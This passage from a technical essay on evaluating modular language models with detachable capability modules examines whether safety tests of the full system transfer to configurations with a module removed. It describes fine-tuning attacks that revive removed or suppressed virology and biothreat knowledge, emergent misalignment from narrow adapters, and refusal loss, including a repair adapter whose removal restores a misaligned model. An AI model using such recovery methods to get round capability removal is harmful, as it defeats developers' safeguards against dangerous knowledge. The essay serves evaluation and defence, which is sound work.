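| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |

With LoRA, the assumption fails on virology. The virology adapter is on in both configurations, but the model predicts virology texts clearly better when it is the only adapter on. The 90% confidence intervals, over three training runs, are 0.937 to 0.965 for the single adapter and 0.736 to 0.824 for all four. A developer who tested only the full system would underestimate the virology ability of the version a vaccine laboratory receives. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, the full system would be below it and the laboratory's version above it.

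On cybersecurity, the full LoRA system scores 0.790, and a configuration without the cybersecurity adapter scores 0.723. The gain from attaching that adapter is small because the other three adapters interfere so much. With slightly more interference, a model would score higher without its cybersecurity adapter.

GRAM comes much closer to satisfying the assumption. Its virology score is 0.985 with one module and 0.948 with four, and the confidence intervals overlap. Roland and colleagues describe the performance as constant, which is consistent with the data. But the score was lower with more modules, as LoRA's was, and three runs are too few to rule out a small violation. Averaged over all four subjects, GRAM scored 0.965 when each module ran alone and 0.926 when they all ran together, compared with 0.979 and 0.811 for LoRA.

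How much this matters for safety is less clear. A fall from 0.951 to 0.780 corresponds to a rise in loss of only about 2% on the invented learning curve used earlier to illustrate the compute ratio. The LoRA result refutes the ceiling assumption as a general rule about modular models. But it does not establish that a full-system test would miss a dangerous ability in practice, because nobody has tested these configurations on dangerous tasks.

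### Why modules interfere

Part of the explanation may be simple algebra. Roland and colleagues attached their adapters to both matrices of each MLP block. Call the matrices $U$ and $V$, and ignore the non-linear function between them. With adapters 1 and 2 attached, the block computes

$$(V + V_1 + V_2)(U + U_1 + U_2)\,x,$$

where $U_1$ and $V_1$ are the first adapter's corrections and $U_2$ and $V_2$ are the second's. Multiplying this out gives nine terms. Two of them, $V_1U_2x$ and $V_2U_1x$, mix the adapters, and neither adapter ever trained with those terms present. With four adapters there are twelve such terms in every block.

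GRAM only adds its modules' outputs together within a block, so no mixed products arise there. The modules can still affect one another across layers, because a module in layer 10 receives a vector that other modules changed in layers 1 to 9.

Training may matter as much as structure. GRAM's core was trained with modules attached, whereas the LoRA core was fully trained and frozen before any adapter existed. Roland and colleagues say they cannot clearly explain why GRAM combines modules more reliably. Running their LoRA-based version of GRAM with all its adapters attached would help separate the two explanations. If it combined them as reliably as ordinary GRAM, training would be the likelier cause.

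### Training has to cover what will run

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from varying $p_{cr}$, the probability that a batch of general text runs with one random module attached. Roland and colleagues varied it for the small model trained on children's stories and measured how well the model predicted stories on general topics.

With $p_{cr}$ at 0, the core's general score was 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module attached. Detaching a module therefore raised the score, so the ceiling assumption failed for GRAM as well. With $p_{cr}$ between 0.4 and 0.8, both configurations scored about 0.93. With $p_{cr}$ at 1, the core alone scored 0.79.

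At both extremes, one configuration is weak because training left it out. At 0, the aliens module never runs on a story about a lost dog, so nothing in training penalises what it adds there. At 1, the core never runs alone in training, on general or restricted text, so it comes to depend on having some module attached.

If a tester measures general quality with a module attached but the public gets the core alone, the result could be misleading in either direction. The public version would be better than the tested one if the model was trained with $p_{cr} = 0$, but it could be a good deal worse if the model was trained with $p_{cr} = 1$. The tester would need to know $p_{cr}$ or test the core separately.

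Covering more configurations lowers scores on subjects whose modules are attached. As $p_{cr}$ rose from 0 to 1, the average score on these subjects fell from 1.05 to 0.92, because the modules spent more of their training on general text. The score on subjects whose modules were off also fell, from 0.77 to 0.71, which is an improvement for access control. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

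The dual-use model used a value of 0.2, so the core ran alone on about 80% of general batches and each of the four modules was attached on about 5%. This is below the range where the two curves met on the children's stories, and the sweep was not repeated on dual-use text. The general score with the virology module attached was 0.960, so there is no sign that 0.2 was too low.

Training doesn't strictly have to cover a configuration for the model to work in it, though. The dual-use GRAM model never ran with all four modules attached during training, yet it scored 0.902 on general text in that configuration. Training with one module at a time seems to have given the core some tolerance for several at once. A developer couldn't have known this without testing, and the LoRA figure of 0.761 is a reason not to assume it.

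A developer who wants to test the full system fairly could include that configuration in training. The experiment with half the labels removed did this in effect, because every module ran on unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues reported results only for the core alone in that experiment, so it is unknown whether training the full system made its scores match those of single modules.

### Effects on the other subjects

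Attaching one module could also make the model better at subjects whose modules are off. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues found very little of this. Across the twelve combinations of an attached module and a removed topic, the largest change came from attaching the module for bygone eras, which raised the score on cultural traditions from 0.851 to 0.865. The effect was larger in filtered models, where adding the stories about bygone eras to the training data raised the score on cultural traditions from 0.844 to 0.885.

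In this small model, a test of the core alone predicted loss on the removed topics well in every single-module configuration. If a rule allows only one module at a time, the core may be a better starting point for predictions than the full system, because a deployment with one module differs from the core by one module and from the full system by three. The result covers only loss on simple stories, so it may not hold for tasks that draw on two subjects at once.

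### Behaviour has no ceiling

Behaviour is what a model does with its abilities. It includes whether the model refuses harmful requests, answers honestly and, when working as an agent, keeps to the systems and actions the user authorised.

The ceiling assumption depends on the idea that fewer modules supply less capability. Whether a model refuses a request, however, depends on the vectors that the request produces inside it and on what post-training has taught it to do with such vectors. A module adds to those vectors, which can make a refusal more or less likely. The full system's refusal rate therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on that of a smaller configuration.

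The right behaviour may also differ between configurations. The vaccine laboratory needs answers to questions that a developer may want the public version to decline, so a 95% refusal rate on virology questions could be a success for the public version and a failure for the laboratory's. Someone has to decide how each configuration should behave before anyone can test it.

Detaching a module may make an assistant less honest about what it doesn't know. During post-training, an assistant learns roughly when to answer and when to admit that it doesn't know. If the virology module is attached during that training, the assistant may keep answering virology questions just as readily after an operator detaches the module and it no longer knows the answers. The children's story model did something similar but harmless when its alien module was off and it wrote fluently about robots. No one has tested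 whether an assistant built this way would make up answers about virology.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment gives the strongest reason to doubt that a module affects only its own subject. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 to describe a model that becomes misaligned across many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a model trained to give risky financial advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money.

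A very small adapter can be enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a setup, taken from earlier work by Turner and colleagues, with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1 on a frozen model. An adapter of rank 1 changes a matrix's output from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + \alpha\,b\,(a^{\top}x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are single vectors and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, set at 256 in this case. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add a larger or smaller amount of the same vector $b$. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it has only 8,192 numbers. Keeping a module small is therefore no guarantee that its effects stay narrow.

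The effect may be less dependable than this suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* questions in its subtitle whether emergent misalignment, and its reversal by further training, is robust at all. It fine-tunes models on financial advice in three consecutive rounds, with both the rank-1 adapter and a larger set of rank-32 adapters. The choice of data favours a strong effect, since risky financial advice had produced the most misalignment in the earlier experiments.

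Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, affecting some test questions much more than others. They compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the change on unrelated test questions was moderately to highly similar to the change on the training prompts. Such spillover would make a full-system behaviour test unreliable.

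Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. However, the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this also works for modules, a developer could use the core's activity to choose which questions to retest in each configuration, which would take less work than repeating every test. But the study used ordinary fine-tuned models, and nobody has tried this on a model with selectable modules.

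The training data in these studies differs importantly from GRAM's. The adapters learned from deliberately bad advice, while GRAM's virology module learns from research papers, which don't model bad conduct towards a user. A module trained on working attack code would be a closer parallel to the adapters. The studies show that a narrow module can change behaviour outside its subject, but not how often a module trained on ordinary technical literature would do so.

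The repair method in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows how a full-system test could go badly wrong. To repair a misaligned model, the researchers merged the harmful adapter into the model's weights, attached a fresh adapter, and trained the fresh one on good examples. The merged weights are $W' = W + BA$, and the repaired weights are $W' + B'A'$. Training the repair leaves $W'$ unchanged, so detaching the second adapter restores the misaligned model exactly. If a product were built this way, the full system could pass every behaviour test while the core alone failed. The researchers merged the adapter for an experiment and were not proposing a product, but a developer who fixes a problem by adding an adapter, and later lets operators detach it, would create the same situation.

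### Harmless fine-tuning

An adapter trained on harmless material can also weaken refusals, but the evidence is mixed. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), plain LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, caused "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. The paper mainly presents a training method that protects refusals, and plain LoRA is its baseline.

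A broader study reached a different result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, including GSM8K. They tried four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset, varying the rank and the choice of matrices. This made 80 training runs, each with five passes through the data. After every pass, they tested the model on 1,840 unsafe requests from several benchmarks, and a classifier called Llama Guard judged whether the answers were harmful.

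Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average than at the start. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as at the start, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started out quite harmful, had improved.

The two studies share one nearly identical setup, in which both trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with LoRA. One reports a substantial loss of safety, while the other reports almost no lasting change on average across its datasets. Differences in rank, learning rate, length of training, test questions and judge could all contribute. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that arbitrary training settings can produce almost any conclusion about safety, so researchers across the field should choose settings by how well the model learns its task, as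 a practitioner would.

They also found a measurement fault that matters for narrow modules. Two of their datasets train a model to answer with a single letter or word, and models trained on them often answered the safety questions with a stray, unhelpful letter. Llama Guard judged many of these answers unsafe, so a tester relying on it would conclude that the adapter had made the model dangerous when it had made the model incoherent. A tester who counts any answer without harmful content as safe could make the opposite mistake and pass a model that has stopped working. A behaviour test of a single-module configuration therefore needs a check that the configuration can still hold a normal conversation.

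The result of a test also depends on what it measures. In one comparison, Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings did not agree with the results of a second classifier that labeled whether a model had complied or refused. A model can comply with a request harmlessly, for instance by giving general safety information. A lower refusal rate and greater harmfulness are therefore separate findings, and a developer comparing two configurations should use the same measure for both.

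In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, training on adversarial data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plainly harmless prompts by about 30 percentage points, while the control training changed them by only 0.2 points. The large change therefore came from the adapter's training data, not from LoRA fine-tuning itself, so a safety result for one module is poor evidence about a module trained on different data.

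### Safety as a separate module

The nearest thing to a test of behaviour across configurations comes from research on building models in parts. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started with a 7-billion-parameter assistant and trained four extra experts for it, in mathematics, program code, tool use and safety. They then merged the experts into one mixture-of-experts model with a trained router. The safety expert learned to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They measured the model each time they added an expert, with the following average scores out of 100:

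| Model | Safety | Chat | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 51.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 25.3 |
| + mathematics | 69.5 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 21.0 |
| + code | 72.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 19.9 |
| + tool use | 74.9 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 45.8 |
| + safety | 94.0 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 45.6 |

The complete model has a safety score of 94.0. Without the safety expert, the score falls to 74.9, while performance in mathematics and tool use stays about the same. If the experts were detachable, an operator who left out the safety expert would keep the useful abilities and lose much of the caution, and a behaviour test on the complete model would not reveal this.

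The mathematics expert raised the safety score by 18 points, although nobody designed it to. This may be because Morrison and colleagues mixed general instruction data into its training. The adapters in the emergent misalignment studies, by contrast, made safety worse. This difference is what one would expect if there is no general rule about whether a module improves or worsens safety.

In the chat column, the original assistant scored 48.9 on conversation and instruction-following, ten points higher than the complete model. This is a second counterexample to the ceiling assumption, measured on tasks instead of prediction loss.

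These figures do not quite test detachable modules, because each row is a separately assembled model. The researchers retrained the router for each one, and merging the experts also averages some of the shared weights. Switching off the safety expert inside the finished model might give a different score from 74.9. No published study appears to have taken one trained model with detachable modules and measured its refusals, or its success at dangerous tasks, across configurations.

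### The missing stage

Such a study would need a modular assistant, but GRAM has produced only text predictors, so the effect of post-training on the separation between modules is still unknown. Roland and colleagues leave training a GRAM model to follow instructions to future work.

Morrison and colleagues give a reason to expect complications. They first kept all the shared layers frozen while training their experts, as earlier researchers had done in pre-training. This worked for adding knowledge but made post-training results significantly worse. They suggest that post-training has to change broader behaviour, including attention patterns, and that changing the experts' weights alone is not enough. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, they let every shared weight change.

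If the same is true of GRAM, a developer will have to change the core, which every configuration uses, during post-training. Examples that discuss viruses could then teach the core some virology, unless the developer keeps applying the labels and update rules from pre-training. That would undermine the capability separation even if every pre-training measurement was excellent.

Which modules the developer attaches during post-training would probably matter too, for the same reason that $p_{cr}$ matters in pre-training. If the developer teaches refusals only with the full system, the core may come to rely on the modules for them, and the public version could refuse less reliably. Teaching refusals only with the core alone has a different risk, since a module attached later may disrupt them. The obvious remedy is to mix configurations during post-training, but this is only an analogy with the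 results on general text, and no experiment has tested it.

Because no results from post-trained modular models are available, the entries on capability and general performance in the table below are based mainly on prediction loss. The entries on refusals are based on argument and on studies of other kinds of model.

| Result for the full system | Does it carry over to one module? | Does it carry over to the core alone? |
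|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | Only if the attached module or the core supplies it. GRAM scored about the same on virology with one module as with four, while LoRA scored higher with one. | No. The core may keep part of it and needs its own test. |
| Lacks the capability | Only under the ceiling assumption, which failed for summed LoRA adapters. | Only under the same assumption. On general text it failed for GRAM with $p_{cr}$ at 0. |
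| Refuses harmful requests | No. A module can raise or lower refusals. | No. Refusals may depend on a module that is now missing. |
| Performs well in general | Probably, if training ran that module on general text. | Only if training also ran the core alone. With $p_{cr}$ at 1 its score fell to 0.79. |

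## Is a detached capability gone or only harder to reach?

When a developer detaches the virology module and serves the rest, the safety argument depends on the claim that this configuration can't do virology. A model that answers virology questions badly may lack the knowledge in its weights, which researchers call removal, or may still hold it there while later training keeps it out of the answers, which they call suppression. An evaluator has to test the claim because suppressed knowledge can come back, sometimes after very little work.

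*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and further training on a related task soon revives the hidden capabilities.

Ranking removal methods by their default scores can favour one that is easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested ways to prevent or remove medical knowledge in models of up to 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One method, RMU, is an unlearning technique that pushes a finished model's internal activity on medical text towards a random vector. Another, which they call DETER, is applied throughout pretraining to limit medical knowledge. In the largest models, RMU looked more thorough because it raised the loss on correct answers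 to medical questions by 4.69, compared with 4.09 for DETER. But after further training on only 0.15 million tokens of medical papers, the RMU model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, about fourteen times as many.

### The elicitation test

Roland and colleagues test whether a capability is gone by trying to bring it back. They take a copy of a configuration, train it further on a small sample of text from a removed subject, and measure its loss on other text from that subject. For the dual-use models, the sample is 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 0.5 million tokens in total. For models with 800 million parameters, that is roughly 1.3% of the text on each subject in the original training data. They keep the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest loss, so the test measures the attack at its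 most successful. They then convert that loss to a compute ratio called the elicited forget score.

Any model learns something from half a million tokens of virology, so the score needs to be compared with that of a model trained with data filtering. The filtered model never saw the labelled virology texts, so most of what it gains must be new learning from the sample. If a GRAM model with its virology module ablated gains about as much, there is no sign of hidden knowledge. If it gains far more, the sample has probably revived knowledge the model already had.

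Fine-tuning is a useful test even for a commercial model that only its developer can modify, because it is a stronger attack than most prompts. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works for the view that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the capability altogether. But the test applies only to a copy without the module, and someone who steals the whole weights file can switch the module on.

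### What came back

For the children's stories, Roland and colleagues used a smaller attack of 128 sequences per topic and 75 training steps. The scores are again compute ratios, and the last column is calculated from their values to three decimals.

| Method | Forget score before | Forget score after | Share of the gap to 1.0 that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
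| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| LoRA branching | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

GRAM gained almost exactly as much as filtering, as one would expect if ablating the module had removed the knowledge. MaxEnt, the unlearning method, recovered almost completely. The filtered models, which started without these topics, learned little from the sample, so most of MaxEnt's gain was probably knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

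GRAM's result depends on how the developer trained the model. The sweep varied $p_{as}$, the chance that a restricted text also updates the core. Elicitation raised the forget score from 0.69 to 0.78 when $p_{as}$ was 0 and from 0.89 to 0.97 when it was 1. At the higher setting, elicitation closed about 70% of the gap and left the model close to MaxEnt's level. Ablating a module from a model trained that way mostly hides the capability, so an evaluator can't conclude that a capability is gone just because the developer used GRAM.

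The elicited score also rose modestly as the number of removable topics increased from four to twenty, ranging from about 0.71 to 0.84. Attached modules scored about 0.9 in the same experiment, so at the upper end of that range an attacker with a small sample could recover most of what a module adds. Roland and colleagues attribute the rise to the fixed training budget, which left less text for each topic.

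On the dual-use text at 800 million parameters, GRAM, filtering and LoRA branching all held up well, and the two modular methods, GRAM and LoRA branching, performed about equally well. MaxEnt failed again despite its low default score.

Elicitation also became less effective as models grew. For GRAM, LoRA branching and filtering alike, the elicited score was well above the default forget score at 50 million parameters, and the gap narrowed at larger sizes. Part of this trend comes from the test's design, which kept the sample at 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew. The sample amounted to about 22% of the original virology text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model, a decline that Roland and colleagues acknowledge. Their results support the claim that a larger model is harder to restore for an attacker with a fixed collection of texts, but don't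 show what happens when the collection grows with the model.

### A more determined attacker

Roland and colleagues describe their budget as that of a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with much more data or computing power, even from filtered models. Nobody has published a larger attack on GRAM. Filtered models give the best indication of how a larger attack might turn out, since GRAM has matched them so closely in the smaller tests.

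O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on biological threats, about 8% of the total. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of such papers, nearly 600 times the sample in the GRAM test. They report that the filtered models resisted all of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand.

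They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a customer with no bad intentions might. The filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats did not change, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. A developer who suppresses a capability could therefore lose the protection through routine fine-tuning, without an attack.

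Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost, so O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. They think the need for good data is more likely to limit an attacker. The 24,453 documents used in their attack were collected as part of a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and those documents are fairly harmless. Collecting truly dangerous ones would probably take more expertise, though O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between such effort and an attack's success is poorly understood.

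Glarou and Jaggi's results look much less reassuring at first. Their filtered model of about 1 billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after further training on 0.10 million tokens. Roland and colleagues' filtered models of similar size withstood five times as much text. Filtering alone also didn't become harder to undo as models got larger. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens.

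The studies probably differ because they define recovery differently. Roland and colleagues' reference model had trained on virology papers from the same source as the test. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained only on educational web pages, so it had little practice predicting medical papers. Their attacker trained directly on such papers, and some of the rapid gain may have come from learning the layout and phrasing of medical abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues instead scored answers to questions. There is no single answer to how much training undoes the removal, so a developer who reports a figure should also say what counted as recovery.

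DETER makes a removed capability considerably harder to recover. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. This tripled the fine-tuning needed to recover the capability at 113 million parameters and multiplied it by 20 at 1 billion, with little loss of general ability. The attacker still succeeded against every method, and 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is only about 0.01% of the amount of data used to pretrain the model. In principle, a developer could apply the same kind of step to the core of a modular model while the module kept learning, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

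### Loss, exams and absolute ability

All the GRAM scores are based on loss. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that loss strongly predicts performance on real tasks, but they concede that it may not give a complete picture. Researchers have few alternatives when testing small models, whose accuracy on exam questions can be close to chance. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, whether or not the model would have chosen it.

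Multiple-choice exams can also mislead evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option test of knowledge related to biological threats, where blind guessing would score about 25%. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. When they attacked the models by altering their internal activity, the filtered models improved on the multiple-choice test but not on the second version. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models to guess better. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice result might have concluded that dangerous knowledge had returned.

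Even with elicitation, a compute ratio is still relative to a model of the same size. Suppose a very large core has an elicited forget score of 0.4, the same as a filtered model of its size. Detaching the module then worked as well as filtering, but the core may still be capable enough in virology to help an attacker. To rule that out, the evaluator has to set a fixed standard, such as a score on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and check that the core stays below it after elicitation.

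### Knowledge that stays in the core

Some knowledge stays because the removed subject overlaps with subjects the developer wants to keep. Glarou and Jaggi measured this overlap between medicine and biology. The table shows how much each method raised the loss of their 1-billion-parameter models on correct answers in the two subjects, compared with the unfiltered model.

| Method | Rise on medicine | Rise on biology |
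|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Every method damaged biology. DETER damaged it least relative to medicine, about a seventh as much, while filtering whole documents damaged it about a third as much as medicine. Because the subjects overlap, a developer who chooses to protect biology also leaves some ability in the others: a core that is good at biology has already learned part of what it needs for medicine or virology.

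A model can also pick up knowledge from passages scattered through its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that early language models sometimes learned things that seemed to be absent from their training data, and that researchers could prompt one of them to produce basic French. They add that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Filtering single tokens can remove such a passage and keep the rest of the document. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, it raised the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery from 0.10 to 0.23 million tokens.

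GRAM labels whole batches, so a paragraph on virology in a general web page trains the core like any other general text. In the main experiments, Roland and colleagues labeled text by dataset. They labeled virology papers from a biomedical archive as virology and educational web pages as general text, whatever the pages discussed. Their filtered models trained on the same web pages, so matching results from GRAM and filtering don't rule out that both learned virology from those pages.

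### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it hasn't learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

Circuit breaking was more useful than filtering when the model was given an abstract containing the answer. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even with the abstract. No defence worked against an attacker who fine-tuned the model before giving it the abstract.

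These questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. They test whether a model can find an answer in a short text, which is much simpler than combining many papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model gives an attacker limited extra help with information that is easy to search for, because the attacker could search for it themselves. This is less reassuring for a very capable core, which might understand a difficult paper that the attacker could not.

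Nobody has published an open-book test of a GRAM model, but there is little reason to expect a different result, because the ability to read and reason is in the core, which is always active. If users will be able to search the web or upload documents, the evaluator should test the configuration with the same tools.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also presented their work on the forum LessWrong, where one exchange was about whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The author replied that it would, and that the same question applies to data filtering. If someone feeds a closed model large amounts of virology, the developer can monitor that text and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. Supplying the knowledge this way also requires more computation from the attacker, since the model may have to read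 millions of tokens to get what it would otherwise have learned in training.

This is a reasonable defence of modules as one layer of protection. It allows for a detached capability returning through the prompt and relies on a monitor to detect it. Monitoring works only where the developer controls the computer running the model. Once a core's weights are public, an attacker can give the model any text without being monitored.

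Developers could also use this weakness to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge. The vaccine laboratory would get virology from the database, and the provider could change the contents without retraining the model. But retrieval is a poor substitute for training when a task draws on a large field. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that retrieval requires more computation for each request, limits how much new material a model can use at once, and is less effective at combining knowledge from several subjects. They see retrieval and training as complementary.

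### A guarantee by construction

An elicitation test can recover a detached capability, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the capability is gone. O'Brien and colleagues describe results like theirs as only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack might succeed. The alternative to relying on such tests is to design the model so that restricted data can't affect the output.

Tiwari and colleagues take this approach. They divide the training data into security domains, such as the code repositories of different teams in a company, and give each user a policy $a$ that lists the domains the user may access. Let $M_D(a,x)$ be the probabilities that a model trained on the data $D$ gives to all possible outputs for a request $x$. The model satisfies non-interference if, for every request and every pair of datasets,

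$$D =_a D' \;\Rightarrow\; M_D(a,x) = M_{D'}(a,x),$$

where $D =_a D'$ means that the two datasets are identical in every domain the policy allows. In practical terms, suppose a developer replaced every document in the forbidden domains with cookery recipes and trained the model again. The user's answers would have to have exactly the same probabilities as before.

Tiwari and colleagues freeze a model trained on public data and train a separate adapter on each domain, so a domain's documents influence only that domain's adapter. At inference, the system selects the most relevant adapters from those the user may access and combines them. A router trained on all the data could leak information through its choice of adapters, so the system bases each choice only on information from accessible domains. In tests with 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories as stand-ins for security domains,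 their models had 38% to 62% better perplexity than models trained only on public data, and the selection added at most 1.9% to the running time.

GRAM gives no such guarantee when $p_{as}$ is above zero, as in the dual-use models, because some virology batches then update the core. Replacing those texts with recipes would change the core and therefore the answers of every configuration.

Even setting $p_{as}$ to zero would not ensure strict non-interference, because GRAM trains the core on some general batches while a random module is attached. That module's output depends on the restricted texts it has learned from, and the output affects how the core's weights change. The probability of attaching a module on general text, $p_{cr}$, would also have to be zero. Yet on the children's stories, raising $p_{cr}$ from 0 to 1 lowered the elicited forget score from 0.90 to 0.83. The removal became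 more robust to the attack even though modules could influence the core in this way, so the formal guarantee and the elicitation test measure different things.

LoRA branching comes much closer to the guarantee, because the developer freezes the core before training on any restricted subject. If the labels are correct, virology texts affect only the virology adapter. LoRA branching also matched GRAM in the elicitation tests, so there is good reason to prefer it when a deployment needs only one module. Its weakness is interference between several adapters, described in the previous section.

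Non-interference guarantees that restricted documents do not influence the core, but a capability can have other sources. This hardly matters for a company's private code, because the secrets are only in the restricted repositories. Virology, however, also appears in textbooks, news reports and web pages. If the public data contains enough of it, the core can learn virology while the model still satisfies the definition of non-interference. A developer with a guarantee by construction therefore still needs an elicitation test before claiming that a configuration lacks the capability.

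## How many configurations have to be tested?

If a test result for one configuration doesn't reliably carry over to another, a developer has to test every configuration that users can reach. With $n$ modules, there are $2^n$ configurations if users can combine modules freely, and $n + 1$ if they can attach at most one at a time. Allowing up to two at a time gives a number in between.

| Modules | One at a time | Up to two | Free combination |
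|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Roland and colleagues present the last column as an advantage, since a single training run could supply every combination. But each combination would still have to be tested, and if modules can be combined freely, each new module doubles the number of configurations to test.

The GRAM paper reports scores for six of the sixteen configurations: the core alone, each of the four modules on its own, and all four together. It reports none for the six pairs or the four triples, so its claim that GRAM supports arbitrary subsets rests on tests with zero, one or four modules. GRAM predicted text about as well with four modules as with one, so it would be surprising if a pair did much worse. But this reasoning applies only to prediction loss, not to refusals or other behaviour.

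The number of configurations matters most for tests that need a lot of compute. Sending a few thousand short prompts to each of eleven configurations takes little compute, but elicitation requires a separate fine-tuning run for every subject that each configuration is supposed to lack. If there are ten modules and only one can be attached at a time, the core lacks ten subjects and each of the other ten configurations lacks nine, so elicitation takes 100 runs, compared with 5,120 if modules can be combined freely.

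### What a clean result can show

Suppose a developer sends 3,000 harmful requests to a model and it refuses all of them. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

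Researchers in drug safety call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Testers can apply it to each configuration in the same way, using the number of runs for that configuration.

If a developer runs a single configuration 3,000 times without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Splitting those runs among eleven configurations leaves about 272 for each and raises the bound to about 1.1%. Splitting them among 1,024 leaves about three for each. The rule of three is meant for samples of more than 30, so the bound for three clean runs has to come from the exact formula, which gives 63%. To get the 0.1% bound for every configuration, the developer would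 need 33,000 clean runs under the one-at-a-time rule and about 3.1 million under free combination.

The developer does not have to divide the runs equally. With 2,000 runs on the public core and 100 on each of the ten other configurations, the bounds would be 0.15% for the core and 3% for each of the others. This split may be sensible if millions of people use the core and a few vetted laboratories use the rest, but it gives the weakest evidence about the configurations with the most dangerous knowledge.

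These bounds also assume that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an automated judge catches only half of a model's harmful answers, 3,000 runs with no detected failures support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%. A bound obtained with ordinary harmful requests also does not apply to an attacker who searches for the prompts most likely to work.

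### When results can be pooled

A developer may want to combine the runs from all eleven configurations and keep the 0.1% bound. This is legitimate if the claim is about the average failure rate across all use, and the test runs are spread over the configurations in the same proportions as real requests. But an average can hide a bad configuration. Suppose the virology configuration, used by one laboratory, handles 0.1% of requests and fails on 10% of them, while the others never fail. Only about three of the 3,000 runs would use it, so the combined test would show no failures nearly three-quarters of the time.

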